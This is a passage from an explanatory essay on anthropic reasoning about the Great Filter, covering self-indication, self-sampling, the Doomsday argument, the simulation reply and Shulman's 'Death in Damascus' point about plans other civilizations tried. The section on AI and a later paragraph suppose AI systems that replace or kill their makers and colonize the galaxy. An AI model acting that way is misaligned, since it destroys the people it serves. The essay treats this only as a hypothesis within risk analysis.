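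Olson and Ord propose a test of self-indication. If it is right, fast spacecraft should be surprisingly hard to build, and Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send probes at a fifth of the speed of light, should run into frustrating difficulties. If much faster craft turn out to be practical, something is wrong with the reasoning, and the warning about human survival loses its support. But Starshot could also fail for ordinary reasons, such as cost, and the prediction is weaker if existing surveys would already have noticed some expanding civilizations.

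### What this means for AI

Grace's argument makes some dangers from AI look more likely and others less likely. A war that destroys both people and machines can happen on many planets without preventing civilizations from appearing elsewhere. An AI that replaces its makers and spreads, however, would take over planets where other observers might have evolved, and astronomers would probably see it. If most civilizations ended that way, they would have to be rare to explain why we see no such AI, and self-indication counts against worlds where civilizations are rare.

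The table shows the effect with invented starting odds.

| What usually happens | Starting odds | Civilizations at our stage under an empty sky | Odds after self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilizations are rare, and they expand | 40% | 1 | 0.2% |
| Civilizations are rare, and AI replaces them and expands | 40% | 1 | 0.2% |
| Civilizations are common, and they end silently | 20% | 1,000 | 99.6% |

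A reader commenting on *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace's summary of her later thesis, concluded that AI is less of a concern relative to other existential risks than people had thought. That follows for AI that outlives its makers and spreads visibly, but not for an automated war that destroys both sides or a recipe for ruin that people discover with AI's help. Those endings are silent, and the same reasoning makes them more likely.

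However, the argument can't show that AI is the cause, because it raises the odds of every silent ending that most civilizations might face, including plagues and permanent bans on space travel. It gives someone who initially thought AI was behind one tenth of such endings no reason to raise that share.

### Self-sampling and the Doomsday argument

Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), compares three rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Self-indication reliably raises the estimated risk of human extinction, and so does another rule that usually gives similar answers. Self-sampling can raise it too, but the result depends on whom we count as observers like ourselves.

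Suppose an expanding civilization eventually has a million times as many people as a civilization that ends at our stage. If we count those later people, an observer picked at random from a world where civilizations expand would have about a one in a million chance of living at our stage. In a world where none expands, nearly everyone would live at our stage or earlier. On this count, our position strongly suggests a late filter. If we count only people at our stage, everyone we count in either world is where we are, so our position isn't evidence for or against a late filter.

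When the class includes all humans who will ever live, self-sampling leads to the Doomsday argument, which Bailey uses to support his case. He compares two futures that seem equally likely at first. In one, a catastrophe limits the number of humans who ever live to 100 billion. In the other, humanity spreads into space and the total reaches 10¹⁸. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. If you were picked at random from everyone who ever lives, your chance of being among the first 60 billion would be 60 per cent in the short future and far lower in the long one.

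Bailey makes a mistake in the second division. He sets the long future's population at 10¹⁸ but divides by 10¹⁴, which makes the chance of such an early place 0.0006 instead of 0.00000006.

| Method | Chance that humanity expands |
|---|---|
| Self-sampling, with Bailey's division by 10¹⁴ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Self-sampling, with the correct division by 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10 million |
| Self-indication | 1 in 2 |

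Correcting the mistake makes his conclusion 10,000 times as pessimistic, but the choice of rule matters much more. The long future contains ten million times as many people, so self-indication favours it by ten million to one before you consider your place in the order. Your early place then counts against it by the same factor, which restores the original odds. Bailey mentions the dispute over whom to count as an observer but not this reply.

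Even if the Doomsday argument is sound, it suggests that few humans are still to come, not that the galaxy is silent. An AI that killed everyone next century and then colonized the Milky Way would be consistent with the argument, provided its machines don't belong to the same reference class as humans.

Hanson had rejected the Doomsday argument because he accepted self-indication, so Grace's result was bad news for him. In *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument*, Grace considers why self-indication can defeat the original argument but not the version with a filter. In Bailey's example, exactly one person is the 60 billionth human in each future, so the two futures contain equally many people in your position. In Grace's example, one world has a thousand times as many civilizations in our position as the other, so self-indication favors that world.

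### Does the result depend on the starting odds?

Stuart Armstrong at first accepted Grace's argument, but then objected in *SIA won't doom you* that it depends on which worlds we consider and how likely each seems at the start. One of his examples has four equally likely worlds, two with an early filter and two with a late one. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilizations at our stage as the other. Self-indication raises the probability of each fuller world to one third and lowers that of each emptier world to one sixth, so the chance of a late filter is still one half.

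Grace answered in the comments that Armstrong had compared large worlds that have early filters with smaller worlds that have late ones. If the worlds are the same size, the shift towards a late filter returns. This is a good reply, because there is no obvious reason why a larger world should have an earlier filter.

Armstrong's other objection is that, because we know roughly how old the galaxy is, the relevant civilizations are those that reach our stage at about the same time as we do. It could be that life everywhere takes billions of years to get going, nothing ever stops it, and the galaxy is now full of civilizations just like ours. Armstrong considers this very unlikely, but self-indication favours it too, and it involves no late filter. He expected a full analysis to still show a slightly higher risk of doom. One reader replied that if many civilizations exist now, many probably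 existed a million years ago too, and none of those has visibly expanded.

### The price of rejecting self-indication

The simplest way to avoid Grace's conclusion is to reject self-indication, and Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher gives a reason to do so. Physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to test which is right when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Anyone who accepts self-indication seems committed to agreeing with the philosopher.

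Infinite universes make the problem worse. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that if someone gives any chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us, self-indication requires them to be certain that it exists.

But self-sampling has consequences that are just as strange. Suppose God creates ten people, then tosses a fair coin and creates another 990 if it lands tails. By self-sampling, the first ten should be 99 per cent sure, before the toss, that the coin will land heads. Anyone who chooses self-sampling over self-indication must also either accept the Doomsday argument or find a principled reason to leave future people out of the reference class.

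A third option is to reject both rules. *Antropocentric Bias* argues that this style of reasoning is incoherent. Thomas thinks people should match their beliefs to the known chances in ordinary situations, without letting strange cases about who they might have been interfere. Someone who takes this view can still use evidence from biology and astronomy to locate the filter, but their own existence gives them no extra reason for pessimism.

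### The simulation reply

Xu, whose essay draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argues that even people who accept self-indication should not accept Grace's conclusion. Grace assumes that observers in our apparent position live only in young civilizations that have not yet expanded. But a civilization that had settled many galaxies might run computer simulations of its own past, or of other young civilizations. If the simulated people were conscious, they would have the same experiences as we do, and so would also be observers in our apparent position.

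Xu supposes that an expanding civilization would create a trillion times as many such people per galaxy as would live in all the young civilizations of a world with a late filter. Self-indication would then favour the world with simulations by a trillion to one. Even if someone initially put the chance that such simulations were possible and that anyone would run them at one in a million, they would end up with odds of about a million to one in favour of that world.

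On this view, self-indication implies that we are probably in a simulation and that at least some civilizations get past every filter. It provides little evidence about how many fail along the way. The number of simulated people is greatest when expanding civilizations use nearly all the available resources, and once they do, that number is about the same whether one civilization in ten expands or one in a million.

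Xu presents the argument only as a consequence of self-indication, which Xu doesn't endorse. The argument makes Grace's position hard to defend, because anyone who concludes only that the filter is late has to explain why the number of observers should count in her argument but not in Xu's. Denying that a simulation could be conscious would avoid this problem only if one were almost certain of it. If our choices matter far more outside a simulation, that may be a reason to act as if Grace were right, but it isn't evidence that the filter is ahead.

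### Plans that others have already tried

If there is a late filter, it should also affect which plans we trust. Shulman (2012), in *Future filter fatalism*, opens with the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death says he is coming for him tomorrow, so the man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Shulman argues that a plan to escape a late filter faces a similar problem. If we would think of it and adopt it, many earlier civilizations probably did too, and the silence suggests that it failed them.

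Suppose a million civilizations have reached our stage and one in ten tried a particular plan. If none of those 100,000 went on to expand, we can be 95 per cent confident that the plan works less than about three times in 100,000. If only one civilization in a million would try the plan, we would learn almost nothing from its failure elsewhere. We should put our hopes in a plan only if it is both good on its merits and very unusual. Knowing about the Great Filter is not enough to make our plan unusual, because other civilizations could also have seen an empty sky and worried about what it meant.

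This is a problem for Garrett's recommendations to regulate AI and settle other planets quickly. Both ideas are obvious, so if AI has destroyed nearly all of his 100 million civilizations, millions of them have presumably tried one or the other. The more convincing his explanation of the silence is, the less reason there is to expect his advice to work. But if civilizations are rare, hardly any have tried these plans, and the silence is no evidence against the plans.

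*“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests choosing a plan at random, so that we don't repeat what everyone else did. But other civilizations could do the same. If one plan in a thousand worked and 100 million civilizations each chose at random, about 100,000 would succeed. The essay also notes that random choices could be what destroys civilizations, and proposes choosing at random whether to act randomly.

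Armstrong gives a more practical answer in *The Great Filter isn't magic either*. If civilizations destroy themselves, something specific must cause it, and we can look for evidence of that cause. Even million-to-one odds in favour of a late filter would fall to about even after 20 independent observations that were each twice as likely if there were no late filter. And if a plan required persuading powerful people to take the Great Filter seriously, and this proved very difficult, we would have some reason to think that few other civilizations had managed it.

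He also argues that poorly understood dangers are better candidates for the filter than well understood ones. If the accepted estimate of the risk of nuclear war were 10 per cent, a study that raised it to 20 per cent with excellent data would make nuclear war a worse candidate, because the true figure would then be very unlikely to be 99.99 per cent. A study that lowered it to 5 per cent by finding important facts that everyone had missed could make nuclear war a better candidate, since researchers might have missed others. Armstrong therefore suspects biotechnology, where estimates are poor, more than asteroids, where they are good. Estimates of the danger from AI are at least as uncertain as those for biotechnology, but he rules AI out as the filter.
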